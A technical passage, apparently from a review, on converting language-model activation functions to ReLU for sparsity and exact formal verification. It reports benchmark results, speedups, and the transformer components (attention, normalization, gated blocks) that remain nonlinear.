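Across five models with 0.07 to 1.84 billion parameters, the R-S+ versions returned to their pre-swap loss after at most 1.25 times the budget that a common rule recommends for training a model of that size (20 tokens per parameter). For the 0.81-billion-parameter model, that was about 26 billion tokens, or almost a third of its original training. The models recovered completely compared with their own earlier performance, but they were still learning quickly when the swap took place, so some of that improvement would have happened anyway.

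Falcon and Llama had much less to gain from further training, since they had already been trained on far more text for their size. They also received less fine-tuning, at most 5 percent of the original training in Llama's case. Their performance losses may therefore be closer to what an engineer would see when converting a fully trained model with limited fine-tuning.

The learning rate also affects how fast a model recovers. Lomeli and colleagues put R-S+ into Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters. Immediately after the swap the model was useless. On text like that used for the fine-tuning, its loss rose from 1.711 to 10.256, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 18 percent to about 1 in 28,000. A short run of 2.6 billion tokens repaired nearly all of the damage, but how much remained depended on the peak learning rate:

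| Peak learning rate | Loss above the original after 2.6 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.050 |
| 0.000074 | 0.013 |
| 0.00025 | 0.046 |
| 0.00074 | 0.159 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned their models at a learning rate of 0.000015, near the bottom of this range. They trained for more than ten times as long, which may have made up for the low rate, but a higher rate might have recovered more performance.

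A low learning rate may also explain why switching abruptly from SiLU to ReLU late in training brought no benefit in Lomeli and colleagues' *Stochastic activations*. When the switch came at 95 percent of training, the learning rate had already fallen to a sixtieth of its peak, or about 0.000013, and even the larger model had only about 4 billion tokens left. In the 2026 experiments, training restarted with a new warm-up to the full learning rate.

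Qwen3's collapse right after the swap is surprising, because R-S+ changes each gate's output by at most 0.278. One possible reason is that a second projection multiplies this error along with the gate's output, so the error reaching the down projection has no fixed maximum. Correcting the next layer's biases, as described earlier for plain layers, would also work less well here, because the multiplier varies with the input.

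### New data can cost more than the swap

Qwen3-1.7B is the clearest example of why the control matters. After the short test, Lomeli and colleagues trained the model on more than 100 billion tokens of their own data mixture, once with R-S+ and once with its original SiLU as the control.

| Benchmark | Original Qwen3 | New data, SiLU | New data, R-S+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 39.6% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
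| MBPP (programming) | 55.2% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 65.0% | 57.2% | 56.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.6% | 67.2% | 70.7% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 66.5% | 69.7% | 69.0% |
| Average of 12 short tasks | 51.9% | 49.4% | 49.0% |

Most of the model's loss in programming ability came from the new training data. Its HumanEval+ score fell by 17 points after the swap, but the score of the model that kept SiLU (middle column) also fell, by 15.8 points. Lomeli and colleagues used much less text than Alibaba had used to train Qwen3, and their mixture evidently preserved the model's programming skills poorly. Across the 12 tasks, the new data lowered the score by 2.5 points and the swap lowered it by another 0.4.

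Training on new data can also hide the performance lost in a swap. On HellaSwag, the converted model beat the original by 2.5 points, although it did worse than its control. If RefinedWeb similarly helped Falcon or Llama on some tasks, converting them to ReLU reduced their scores on those tasks by more than a comparison with the originals would indicate.

The damage was hard to detect from the loss on held-out text. On text from the same sources as the new data, the R-S+ model ended with a loss of 1.665, lower than the original's 1.711, so an engineer who looked only at this number would have concluded that the conversion had improved the model.

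Stopping early might not have prevented the problem. At the learning rate Lomeli and colleagues chose, the R-S+ model scored 27.4 percent on HumanEval+ after 2.6 billion tokens, so most of the eventual fall had already happened. There was no SiLU control at that point, so some of the early fall may have come from the swap and been recovered later. The obvious remedy would be to train on data closer to the original mixture. When that is unavailable, training the model to match the original's output probabilities should help, as it did for the pruned models described earlier.

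Even with the control, the average does not show changes in individual answers. The 0.4-point average loss over the 12 tasks includes a 1.6-point drop on a set of easy science questions. On BoolQ, which is not among the 12, the swap raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The R-S+ and SiLU models must therefore have answered at least 3.5 percent of the BoolQ questions differently, and probably more, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

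### Larger models and mixtures of experts

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models lose more or less performance after the swap. Lomeli and colleagues converted a model with 5.8 billion parameters using a recipe that combined R-S+ with a more efficient gate design and a penalty on nonzero activations. Its final loss was 0.65 percent higher than that of a standard SiLU model, compared with 0.93 percent for the same recipe at 0.81 billion parameters.

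*ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports much larger losses for LLaMA models with ReLU in their gates:

| LLaMA size | Average with SiLU | Average with ReLU | Math problems with SiLU | Math problems with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 54.7% | 51.7% | 14.5% | 10.6% |
| 13 billion | 57.9% | 56.1% | 10.8% | 16.4% |
| 70 billion | 69.6% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 36.3% |

The averages cover six benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of multi-step, school-level math problems. GSM8K accounts for about half of the 70-billion-parameter model's drop in average score, but that model also lost 6.4 points on MMLU.

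The 70-billion-parameter model's result doesn't show that ReLU caused the loss, because these results include no SiLU model with matched training, and Qwen3 lost about 16 points on HumanEval+ from new data alone. The 13-billion-parameter model improved on the math problems, which also suggests that something other than the activation function affected the scores. ReLU could still harm strong models more, or harm multi-step reasoning in particular, where small errors could build up because each step depends on the ones before it. The result is therefore a reason to test reasoning separately after a conversion.

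Mixture-of-experts models are harder to convert. Each of their feed-forward layers contains several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Lomeli and colleagues built a model with eight experts, two of them active at a time, and replaced SiLU with R-S+ inside the experts. After equal further training, the converted model reached a loss of 2.020 and the SiLU version reached 1.981. This gap of 0.039 is almost five times the gap in the dense 0.81-billion-parameter model. The converted model's loss also did not return to 2.008, its value before the swap.

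The experiments don't isolate why the mixture-of-experts model lost more performance than the dense model. Each expert sees only some of the tokens, so it has less data from which to adapt to the new function, which may explain part of the difference. The experts produced fewer zeros than the dense model, 56 percent compared with 69 percent, so the conversion also had less benefit.

### Programming and instruction following

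The swap itself has so far had little measurable effect on programming. After it, Qwen3 scored 1.2 points lower than the SiLU control on HumanEval+ and 0.6 points lower on MBPP. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so 1.2 points is a difference of two problems.

Lomeli and colleagues report similar results in *Stochastic activations* for models trained with a random mixture of SiLU and ReLU. The 3-billion-parameter version solved 12.8 percent of the HumanEval+ problems, the same as the model trained with SiLU throughout. The 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 4.9 percent, compared with 7.3 percent for SiLU, but that difference is only four problems. The larger version averaged 50.9 percent over 12 benchmarks, compared with 51.5 percent for the SiLU model and 48.6 percent for a model trained only with ReLU.

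A converted model can also learn to follow instructions. Lomeli and colleagues took 0.81-billion-parameter models that used R-S+ and a penalty on nonzero activations, and trained them first on long texts and then on examples of good responses. They tested the models on IFEval, where a script checks whether each response obeys explicit constraints such as a word count. The model with a target of 75 percent zero activations satisfied 33.9 percent of the constraints, the same as the SiLU model. The model with a 90 percent target satisfied 32.0 percent.

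These models are too weak for their results to rule out a moderate loss in more demanding conversations. On a chat version of the math problems, a typical score was only about 8 percent, and the variants' scores differed by up to 4.0 points.

The order of training also matters. Lomeli and colleagues converted their models before teaching them to follow instructions, so the models could adapt to the new activation function during the later training. Someone starting from a finished chat model would have to fine-tune it again after the swap, and ordinary web text could weaken its instruction following, just as new data reduced Qwen3's programming ability. Converting the base model first avoids this risk, but the engineer must then repeat the instruction training. Alternatively, the engineer can fine-tune the converted chat model on conversations, training it to match the original model's responses.

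## Gated feed-forward blocks and recipes for more zeros

After the swap to ReLU, 62 percent of the values entering the down projection were zero in Llama, compared with 94 percent in Falcon. Three recipes raise the share of zeros in Llama-type models, to about 90 percent in the best cases: moving ReLU's threshold, adding a second ReLU, and penalizing nonzero activations during fine-tuning. Their published accuracy figures also include the effect of new training data.

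### Which products vanish

Llama's feed-forward block computes two vectors from its input x and multiplies them entry by entry (written ⊙):

```
g = W_gate·x
u = W_up·x
output = W_down·(SiLU(g) ⊙ u)
```

The table shows the products for four neurons before conversion, after the standard conversion (which changes only the gate), and with two of the recipes discussed below.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
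|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1.2 | −0.4 | −2.0 | 0.3 |
| u | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| SiLU(g)·u | −0.461 | −0.241 | 0.191 | 0.345 |
| ReLU(g)·u | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| ReLU(g − 1)·u | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(g)·ReLU(u) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

With ReLU in the gate, a product is zero only where the gate pre-activation g is zero or negative. A negative u changes the product's sign but does not make it zero. The share of zeros therefore equals the share of gate pre-activations that are not positive, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that a considerable share of Llama's are positive.

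It isn't clear how much of the difference the gate causes, because Falcon and Llama also differ in their training data and original activation function. But other converted models with gates have similar shares: 67 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 72 percent for the 13-billion version, and 76 percent for the smaller model that Lomeli and colleagues trained.

None of these recipes removes the multiplication of g by u, which is a separate obstacle to exact encoding.

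### Shifting the threshold

Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed replacing ReLU(x) with ReLU(x − b), where b is a constant. An engineer can choose b from the original model's pre-activations before fine-tuning. For 95 percent zeros, b should be the 95th percentile of those pre-activations, which was about 1 in Llama. An exact verifier can treat the result as an ordinary ReLU with a lower bias.

The shift changes the network more than replacing SiLU with ReLU does. A pre-activation of 1.5 now produces 0.5, an error of 1, more than three times the largest error from that replacement. Mirzadeh and colleagues nevertheless report accuracy on par with plain ReLU, using the same loss and training procedure. In their chart, the shifted version starts out behind and catches up as training continues.

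Song, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *ProSparse* that they could not replicate the claim of nearly 95 percent zeros. They trained a version of Llama 2 with shifted ReLU on 89 billion tokens and reached 68 percent, only three points more than with plain ReLU. However, they used b = 0.1, which they chose for the best performance, so they did not test b = 1 under the same conditions. Their choice suggests that larger shifts reduce accuracy.

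### ReLU on both projections

*Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) observed that conversion leaves the distribution of u unchanged, with many negative values, and therefore applies ReLU to both vectors, a method it calls dReLU. A product is then nonzero only if g and u are both positive. If each were positive a third of the time, independently of the other, one ninth of the products would be nonzero and about 89 percent would be zero.

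This recipe discards large values as well as small ones. In the example, dReLU sets neuron 1's product to zero, although it was the largest under SiLU. Every product is now zero or positive, so any negative contribution to the output has to come from a negative weight in the down projection.

A network trained with dReLU from the start seems to tolerate well having most of its gated products set to zero. Song, Xie and colleagues trained two models with 300 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, one with dReLU and one with SiLU in the gate. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SiLU. When they kept only the largest 10 percent of the products in each model, it rose to 29.19 with dReLU and 112.36 with SiLU.

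The evidence is weaker for finished models. Song, Xie and colleagues converted Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral-47B by training them on 150 billion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic papers. They then gave the models instruction training that included a set of math word problems.

| | Mistral, original | Mistral, dReLU | Mixtral, original | Mixtral, dReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
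| Zeros | | 90% | | 85% in each expert |
| GSM8K (math problems) | 40.2% | 50.8% | 58.9% | 68.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 44.1% | 46.6% | 48.6% | 56.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.7% | 63.9% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 61.4% | 62.2% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 83.3% | 82.2% | 86.6% | 85.2% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 79.2% | 76.2% | 83.4% | 82.2% |

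The average over the six tasks rose by about two points for both models, and Song, Xie and colleagues conclude that the converted models often surpass the originals. But the original models received none of the additional training, and the largest gain is on math problems, which the new data covered directly. On the four tasks other than GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the average fell by 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.8 for Mixtral. There was no control that kept the original activation, so it is unknown how much dReLU itself lowers the scores.

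### A growing penalty on activations

*ProSparse* keeps the single ReLU in the gate and trains the model to switch it off more often. After an initial period of ordinary fine-tuning with ReLU, Song, Han and colleagues add a penalty to the usual next-token loss:

```
loss = next-token loss + λ · (sum of |ReLU(g)·u| over all neurons and layers)
```

While a neuron is on, the slope of its penalty with respect to g is λ|u|, no matter how small g is. The penalty therefore keeps pushing g down until it reaches zero, then stops. A penalty on the square of the product would push less as the product shrank and would leave many small nonzero values.

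For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, λ was zero for the first 10.5 billion tokens. It then rose in stages from 0.005 to 0.2, following smooth curves to give the model time to adapt, and training ended after 34.6 billion tokens. With a constant λ of 0.1 and the same number of tokens, the model had about as many zeros as with the gradual increase but scored 2.1 points lower on average.

The last value of λ largely determines the final share of zeros. Song, Han and colleagues fitted the percentage of zeros with the formula 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76·λ^0.30), which gives 89 percent for λ = 0.2. Although they fitted the formula for much larger values of λ, it gives 67 percent for λ = 0, close to the result for plain ReLU.

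A final step sets every gate output below a threshold of 0.01 to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. This raised the share of zeros from 88.1 to 89.3 percent. It also makes the function jump from 0 to 0.01 at the threshold, where an encoding with ordinary inequalities would have to allow both values. Someone converting a model for exact verification can skip this step and lose few zeros.

The converted model averaged 38.5 percent on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 38.0 percent for the original. The 13-billion-parameter version, after 134 billion tokens, had 88.8 percent zeros and scored 44.9 percent, compared with 44.1. Song, Han and colleagues describe this as conversion without loss of performance. But they also trained plain and shifted ReLU versions of the smaller model on the same number of tokens, and these show how much the penalty cost:

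| Llama 2 7B | Zeros, 34.6 billion tokens | Score | Zeros, 89.1 billion tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ReLU | 66.0% | 41.4% | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| ReLU(x − 0.1) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 68.4% | 41.4% |
| Growing penalty | 89.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% | 40.7% |

Plain ReLU scored 3.4 points higher than the original model. ReLU is unlikely to have caused that improvement. The training data, which included code and large collections of instructions with answers, is a better explanation. The penalty then removed 2.9 of the 3.4 points. With the larger budget, which allowed a smoother increase in λ, the penalty lowered the score by only 0.9 points. No SiLU model received the same training, so these results don't isolate the effect of the swap.

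The share of zeros also depends on the text. The penalized 7-billion-parameter model had 84 percent zeros on Wikipedia and 98 percent on multiple-choice questions, while a plain ReLU version of Llama 2 stayed between 66 and 68 percent on every kind of text tested. The reported 89 percent is an average over a mixture that includes many instruction examples, so a model used mostly on ordinary prose would have fewer zeros.

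### Dropping small values without ReLU

An engineer who only wants to save computation can keep SiLU or GELU and skip the least important values. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) tested this without retraining in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*. For each vector, they kept the smallest set of entries whose absolute values add up to at least a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. In the SiLU row of the first table, the absolute values add up to 1.238. With p = 0.6, the rule keeps neurons 1 and 4, whose absolute values add up to 0.806, and drops the other two.

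They lowered p until a model retained just 99 percent of its original accuracy, and called the share of zeros at that point its critical sparsity. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it increased steadily with size:

| Gemma 3 model | Zeros tolerated in the product | In the gate | In the block's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 50% | 23% | 29% |
| 4 billion | 59% | 29% | 35% |
| 12 billion | 69% | 42% | 43% |
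| 27 billion | 74% | 53% | 51% |

The trend is less regular in other model families. Qwen2.5 3B tolerated 71 percent zeros in the product, but the 32B model tolerated 66 percent. Tolerance also varied between tasks, so a threshold chosen on one kind of text may do more damage on another. At the size of the converted Llama and Mistral models, the method yields fewer zeros than a good conversion (52 percent for Llama 3.1 8B), but it requires no training.

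*Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), studies models in which the input to every matrix multiplication is sparse. In models trained this way from scratch, the gap to dense models narrowed with model size and grew nonlinearly with the share of zeros. Larger models also tolerated sparsity better when it was imposed after training.

Wang and colleagues found that the gap hardly depended on the number of training tokens. This agrees with the small, persistent gap that Lomeli and colleagues measured after conversion, but it seems to conflict with *ProSparse*, where training on more tokens reduced the performance lost to the penalty by two thirds. The longer *ProSparse* run also changed the penalty schedule, which may account for the difference. Unlike a model trained from scratch, a converted model must also move away from its old activation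 pattern.

Dropping small values does not help with exact verification, because the remaining values still come from a curved function and the set of retained neurons changes abruptly with the input. Choosing that set also takes time, whereas with ReLU the computer only has to check which values are zero. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) reports that selecting the largest 2 percent of activations raised the time for a modified Gemma 2 block during training from 33 milliseconds to 89 with an older method and to 38 with a faster one.

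### What the speedup depends on

A zero in the gate lets the computer skip the matching weights in both the up and down projections, but the computer has to calculate the gate first. The three matrices are the same size, so with a share s of zeros the block still needs 1/3 + (2/3)(1 − s) of its original computation. That is 55 percent at s = 0.67 and 41 percent at s = 0.89. Even if every gate value were zero, the block would be at most three times as fast.

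Actual savings are smaller. Song, Han and colleagues wrote GPU routines that skip only true zeros. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 89 percent zeros, the up projection ran 2.0 times as fast and the down projection 1.5 times. If the gate takes as long as the dense up projection, the whole block runs about 1.4 times as fast. Szatkowski and colleagues report a similar range, 1.3 to 1.5, for methods that drop small values. They note that speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, can make generation up to four times as fast without changing the output.

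Larger speedups rely on predictors, small networks that estimate which neurons will be on before the gate is calculated. PowerInfer, a program that uses them, generated 11.4 tokens per second with the plain ReLU version of Llama 2 7B and 16.3 with the penalized version. The dense model generated 3.7 tokens per second, but it ran on a different, ordinary program. The 1.4-fold difference between the two sparse models is therefore a better measure of the speedup from extra zeros.

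The predictors for the penalized model missed 6.5 percent of the active neurons. A system that skips those neurons computes a different function from the converted network, so a proof about the network would not cover the system. Routines that skip only neurons whose output is exactly zero avoid this problem.

The speedup from zeros depends heavily on hardware, because generating one token at a time takes little arithmetic but a lot of weight loading. With dReLU, Song, Xie and colleagues measured speedups of 2.1 to 2.8 times on CPUs alone and 2.5 to 4.6 times on computers that split the work between CPU and GPU. On a phone, Mixtral went from 0.5 to 11.1 tokens per second. The phone ran PowerInfer-2, which can run models too large for the phone's memory, so avoiding unnecessary loading matters far more there than on a server. All these speedups include the effect of a change of software as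 well as that of the zeros.

Savings shrink as the batch size (the number of tokens processed together) grows, because the computer can avoid loading a neuron's weights only if the neuron outputs zero for every token in the batch. If neurons switched on independently for each token, a model with 67 percent zeros could skip only 4 percent of its neurons in a batch of eight. A model with 89 percent zeros could skip 39 percent in a batch of eight, but only 2 percent in a batch of 32.

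Tokens from the same text overlap much more than this in the neurons they activate. In the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model, Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of the neurons remained unused over the first 150 tokens of a text. If each token activated neurons independently, with 97 percent zeros, only about 1 percent would remain unused. They calculated that this overlap would make speculative decoding 1.27 times as fast when the large model checks 16 tokens at once, and about 1.14 times as fast with 64. The overlap would probably be smaller on a server that processes unrelated requests together.

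*Q-Sparse* (2024) addresses the batch problem by dividing the activations into short blocks and keeping a fixed number in each. GPUs can exploit this regular pattern for many inputs at once. ReLU alone doesn't produce it, because the number of zeros in each block varies with the input.

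## What is still not piecewise linear after the swap

The case for conversion depends on the converted network being piecewise linear. Plain feed-forward networks and most convolutional ones are piecewise linear after conversion, but transformers are not, because their attention and normalization are curved functions regardless of the activation function. In Llama-type models, the gated block is also curved. Researchers have replaced or removed each of these parts in small models, but relufication changes none of them.

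### Networks that need only the swap

If every layer of a network is piecewise linear, so is the whole network. Fully connected and convolutional layers are affine. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighboring values, is piecewise linear, and a residual connection adds a layer's input to its output. After training, batch normalization uses stored averages, so it multiplies each quantity by one constant and adds another. Many classifiers end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is not piecewise linear. A verifier can leave it out because it never changes which class scores highest.

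With ReLU between such layers, the network is piecewise linear. *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline* (Lai, Lim and Liu, 2024) cites the theorem behind this, which also includes the converse, that every continuous piecewise linear function can be written exactly as a ReLU network.

The MLP and ResNet-18 that Shvetsov and colleagues converted therefore became fully piecewise linear, but MaxViT-Tiny did not, because it contains attention. A few purely convolutional designs would also not become fully piecewise linear. ConvNeXt, for example, uses the same kind of normalization as a transformer.

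### A transformer block, part by part

An attention block multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key. Softmax exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The block then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

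| Part | Computation | Before relufication | After relufication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | division by the vector's own scale | curved | curved |
| Queries, keys and values | matrix multiplication | affine | affine |
| Query-key scores | product of two varying vectors | quadratic | quadratic |
| Softmax | exponentials and a division | curved | curved |
| Weighted values | product of varying weights and values | quadratic | quadratic |
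| Residual connection | addition | affine | affine |
| Plain feed-forward block | activation between two matrices | curved | piecewise linear |
| Gated feed-forward block | activated gate times a second projection | curved | piecewise quadratic |

Only the plain feed-forward block becomes piecewise linear. Relufication has this effect in Falcon, but in Llama even the feed-forward blocks stay curved.

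Transformers usually normalize with LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, or with RMSNorm, which only divides by the root mean square. Learned constants then rescale the result. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that an engineer can fold everything except the division into the neighboring layers. The division makes the function curved. For the input (t, 1), the first entry of RMSNorm's output before rescaling is t/√((t² + 1)/2), which is 1 at t = 1, 1.26 at t = 2 and 1.34 at t = 3.

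Some of these parts are further from linear than others. A verifier can express a product as a polynomial equation. It can do the same for normalization by introducing a positive variable s for the standard deviation and requiring that s² equal the variance and that the output times s equal the centered input. Known algorithms can settle any question about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but they are far too slow for large networks. Softmax needs exponentials. With two scores, it is the sigmoid of their difference, so it leads to the same open problem in logic as sigmoid networks. Approximate verifiers for transformers avoid these difficulties by bounding each part, which loses some precision.

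The number of products also depends on the input region. In a language model, the vectors computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If only the last token's vector varies, the keys and values of all earlier tokens are constants. In each attention head, only one score and one weighted value are then products of two varying quantities. The softmax and the normalization are still not piecewise linear.

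### The product in a gated block

After relufication, Llama's feed-forward block is still not piecewise linear, because it computes ReLU(g)·u, where g and u are two projections of the same input. For example, if the input is a single number x and both projections return it unchanged, the product is 0 for negative x and x² for positive x. Since x² is curved, this function, like GELU, has no exact mixed-integer linear encoding.

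dReLU is not piecewise linear either, because it multiplies the two projections wherever both are positive. With g = u = x, ReLU(x)·ReLU(x) is the same function as ReLU(x)·x.

Stacking blocks can raise the degree of the polynomials. Lai and colleagues prove that multiplying two piecewise polynomial functions adds their degrees, and composing them multiplies their degrees. A gated block can therefore double the degree, and ten in a row can reach degree 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

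The product also makes it less useful to prove that a neuron stays on. If a plain ReLU neuron stays on over the whole input region, its output is affine there. In a gated block, the output of such a neuron is g·u, which is still quadratic, so only neurons that stay off can be removed from the verification problem.

Splitting the problem into cases also helps less with a product than with a ReLU neuron. Splitting a ReLU neuron once gives two affine cases, which need no approximation. For the product of g and u, the tightest linear bounds can be off by (range of g) × (range of u) / 4. Halving both ranges divides this error by four, but no finite number of splits removes it.

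For someone who wants to verify the converted model, a model with plain feed-forward blocks, such as Falcon or GPT-2, is a better starting point. Removing the gate from a trained Llama model would delete one of the three matrices in each feed-forward block, a much larger change than replacing SiLU.

### Attention without softmax

Lai and colleagues also examine attention in which ReLU replaces softmax. This removes the exponentials, but the attention is piecewise cubic rather than piecewise linear. A query-key score has degree 2 in the layer's input, ReLU does not raise the degree, and multiplying by the values brings it to 3. A stack of t such layers with plain ReLU feed-forward blocks and no normalization can therefore reach degree 3ᵗ, or 531,441 for 12 layers, the depth of the smallest GPT-2.

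Sparsemax, another substitute, returns the list of non-negative weights summing to 1 that is closest to the list of scores. For the scores t and 0, the first weight is (t + 1)/2 for t between −1 and 1, 0 below that range, and 1 above it. Sparsemax is piecewise linear in the scores and often gives weights of exactly zero, but it leaves the products before and after it unchanged.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, encoded a small transformer of this kind exactly. The network used 14 measurements from each of ten past time steps to predict whether a car was about to leave its lane. It had one layer, two attention heads, ReLU in the feed-forward block and LayerNorm without the division. Liao and colleagues trained it with these parts from the start. It predicted the direction correctly in 98.3 percent of cases, compared with 98.0 percent for a softmax version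 and 97.5 percent for a ReLU network of similar size without attention.

The ReLU network without attention needed only a mixed-integer linear program, but for the transformer, Liao and colleagues had to add quadratic constraints. Even with perturbations limited to the last time step, the problem had about 700 quadratic constraints, 4,000 linear constraints and 2,500 binary variables. Some of the quadratic constraints arise because the sparsemax encoding sorts the scores by multiplying them by binary variables. A better encoding could reduce the number, but the products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values would remain.

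The solver took an average of 2,367 seconds over five test inputs. Of the three inputs reported individually, two hit the time limit of about an hour without a final answer. Tighter bounds on sparsemax and a search that moved outward from the original input in steps cut the average to 223 seconds. The transformer was tiny, with roughly 1,600 neurons by Liao and colleagues' count.

### Removing normalization by fine-tuning

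Normalization is easier to remove than attention. In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), Heimersheim removed LayerNorm from the smallest GPT-2 model. The resulting model had a loss of 3.000 on held-out text, compared with 2.966 for a similarly fine-tuned model that kept LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, the average over the tokens in a batch. The remaining operation is affine and can merge into the next weight matrix. A vector with twice the average standard deviation now comes out twice as large as it would with LayerNorm, so the network must learn to keep its vectors at a steady scale. They added a loss term to encourage this.

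Replacing all the LayerNorms at once damaged the models beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced them one at a time, fine-tuning briefly after each. They started with the LayerNorms before the feed-forward blocks, then replaced those in the attention blocks, and then the final one. They fine-tuned the control models for the same number of steps with LayerNorm intact.

| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm | Difference | Difference on The Pile |
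|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 | +0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 | +0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 | +0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 | +127.8 |

The first three columns of numbers are for OpenWebText, the web-page dataset used for fine-tuning. Longer fine-tuning did not narrow the gap. Lomeli and colleagues similarly found that a small gap remained after they swapped in ReLU-like functions.

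The last column shows results on The Pile, a more varied collection of texts, where the gap between the models with and without LayerNorm grew with model size. The extreme value for GPT-2 XL comes from a few sequences on which the model gave high probability to wrong tokens. Its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. After Baroni and colleagues excluded sequences with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as control characters, the difference from the control model was only 0.017.

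Such failures matter more for verification than their rarity suggests, because an input region can include inputs that trigger them. LayerNorm limits the size of the vector that each block receives, whereas a constant divisor lets an unusually large vector through, which probably explains the extreme outputs. Baroni and colleagues first claimed in their abstract that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling, but later revised this to claim only that comparable performance doesn't require it at inference.

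*Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) describes an alternative that phases out all the LayerNorms inside the network together by smoothly lowering a single coefficient from 1 to 0. The final LayerNorm stays to anchor the scale. Across the four GPT-2 sizes, the losses were in the same range as those of the models by Baroni and colleagues.

Keeping the final normalization may add little work for a verifier. If the property concerns only which token scores highest, dividing all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the answer. An engineer can therefore ignore the division in a final RMSNorm, which has no added constants. The LayerNorm in GPT-2 adds learned constants after the division. The division doesn't scale the part of each token's score that comes from these constants, so the ranking can depend on the standard deviation.

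### A verified circuit in a GPT-2-scale model

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) combined several of these replacements in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, using sparsemax in the attention blocks and LeakyReLU in the feed-forward blocks. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two linear pieces like ReLU but produces almost no zeros.

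Somani trained the model with these functions from the start and, after training, replaced only the normalization and the attention patterns of two heads. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about replacing activation functions after training. Somani says ordinary softmax-trained models still need to be tested.

Somani removed the normalization by replacing all 25 LayerNorms in sequence while fine-tuning the model for 5,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. On OpenWebText, the loss rose by 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, perplexity fell from 57.2 to 52.5, probably because of the extra training, as Somani partly acknowledges. No control with LayerNorm was trained on the same tokens, so removing the normalization may have raised the loss by more than 0.0087.

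Sparsemax and LeakyReLU themselves hurt performance more on WikiText-103. With LayerNorm still in place, the model had a perplexity of 57.2, about 8 percent above the 53.0 of Somani's baseline.

Somani also tried to replace LayerNorm with piecewise linear functions. Some versions made training diverge. The best one limits the total size of a vector's positive and negative entries separately. It trained stably, but its loss was 0.112 higher than that of the model without normalization.

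The products in attention remained, and Somani found direct encodings at this scale intractable. Somani therefore verified only a small part of the network, a circuit for closing a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Two attention heads that contributed to this task were selected, and Somani replaced each one's attention pattern with a program, a rule about token identities and positions. For any given prompt, the rule yields fixed attention weights, so no query-key products are left, and multiplying the values by constants is linear.

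Somani then froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the matrices that read and write their values. This raised perplexity on OpenWebText from 24.7 to 25.6. One of the two program heads was unnecessary for the task, which left a circuit with three connections: from the token embeddings to the first feed-forward block, from that block to the other program head, and from that head to the scores of the two quotation marks.

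On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each mark, the verifier proved four properties:

- the circuit picks the correct mark
- irrelevant changes to the text do not alter its choice
- removing any of the three connections makes some answers wrong
- the choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the final vector

All of this took 66.61 seconds, none of it spent on solver search. An earlier encoding that kept every intermediate quantity as a variable took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt. At that rate, the whole list would take about a week.

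The verifier needed no search because each prompt is a single point. The embeddings are known numbers and the rule fixes the attention weights, so each LeakyReLU pre-activation works out to an exact fraction. Its sign determines which linear piece applies, so there are no cases to split and the scores follow by arithmetic.

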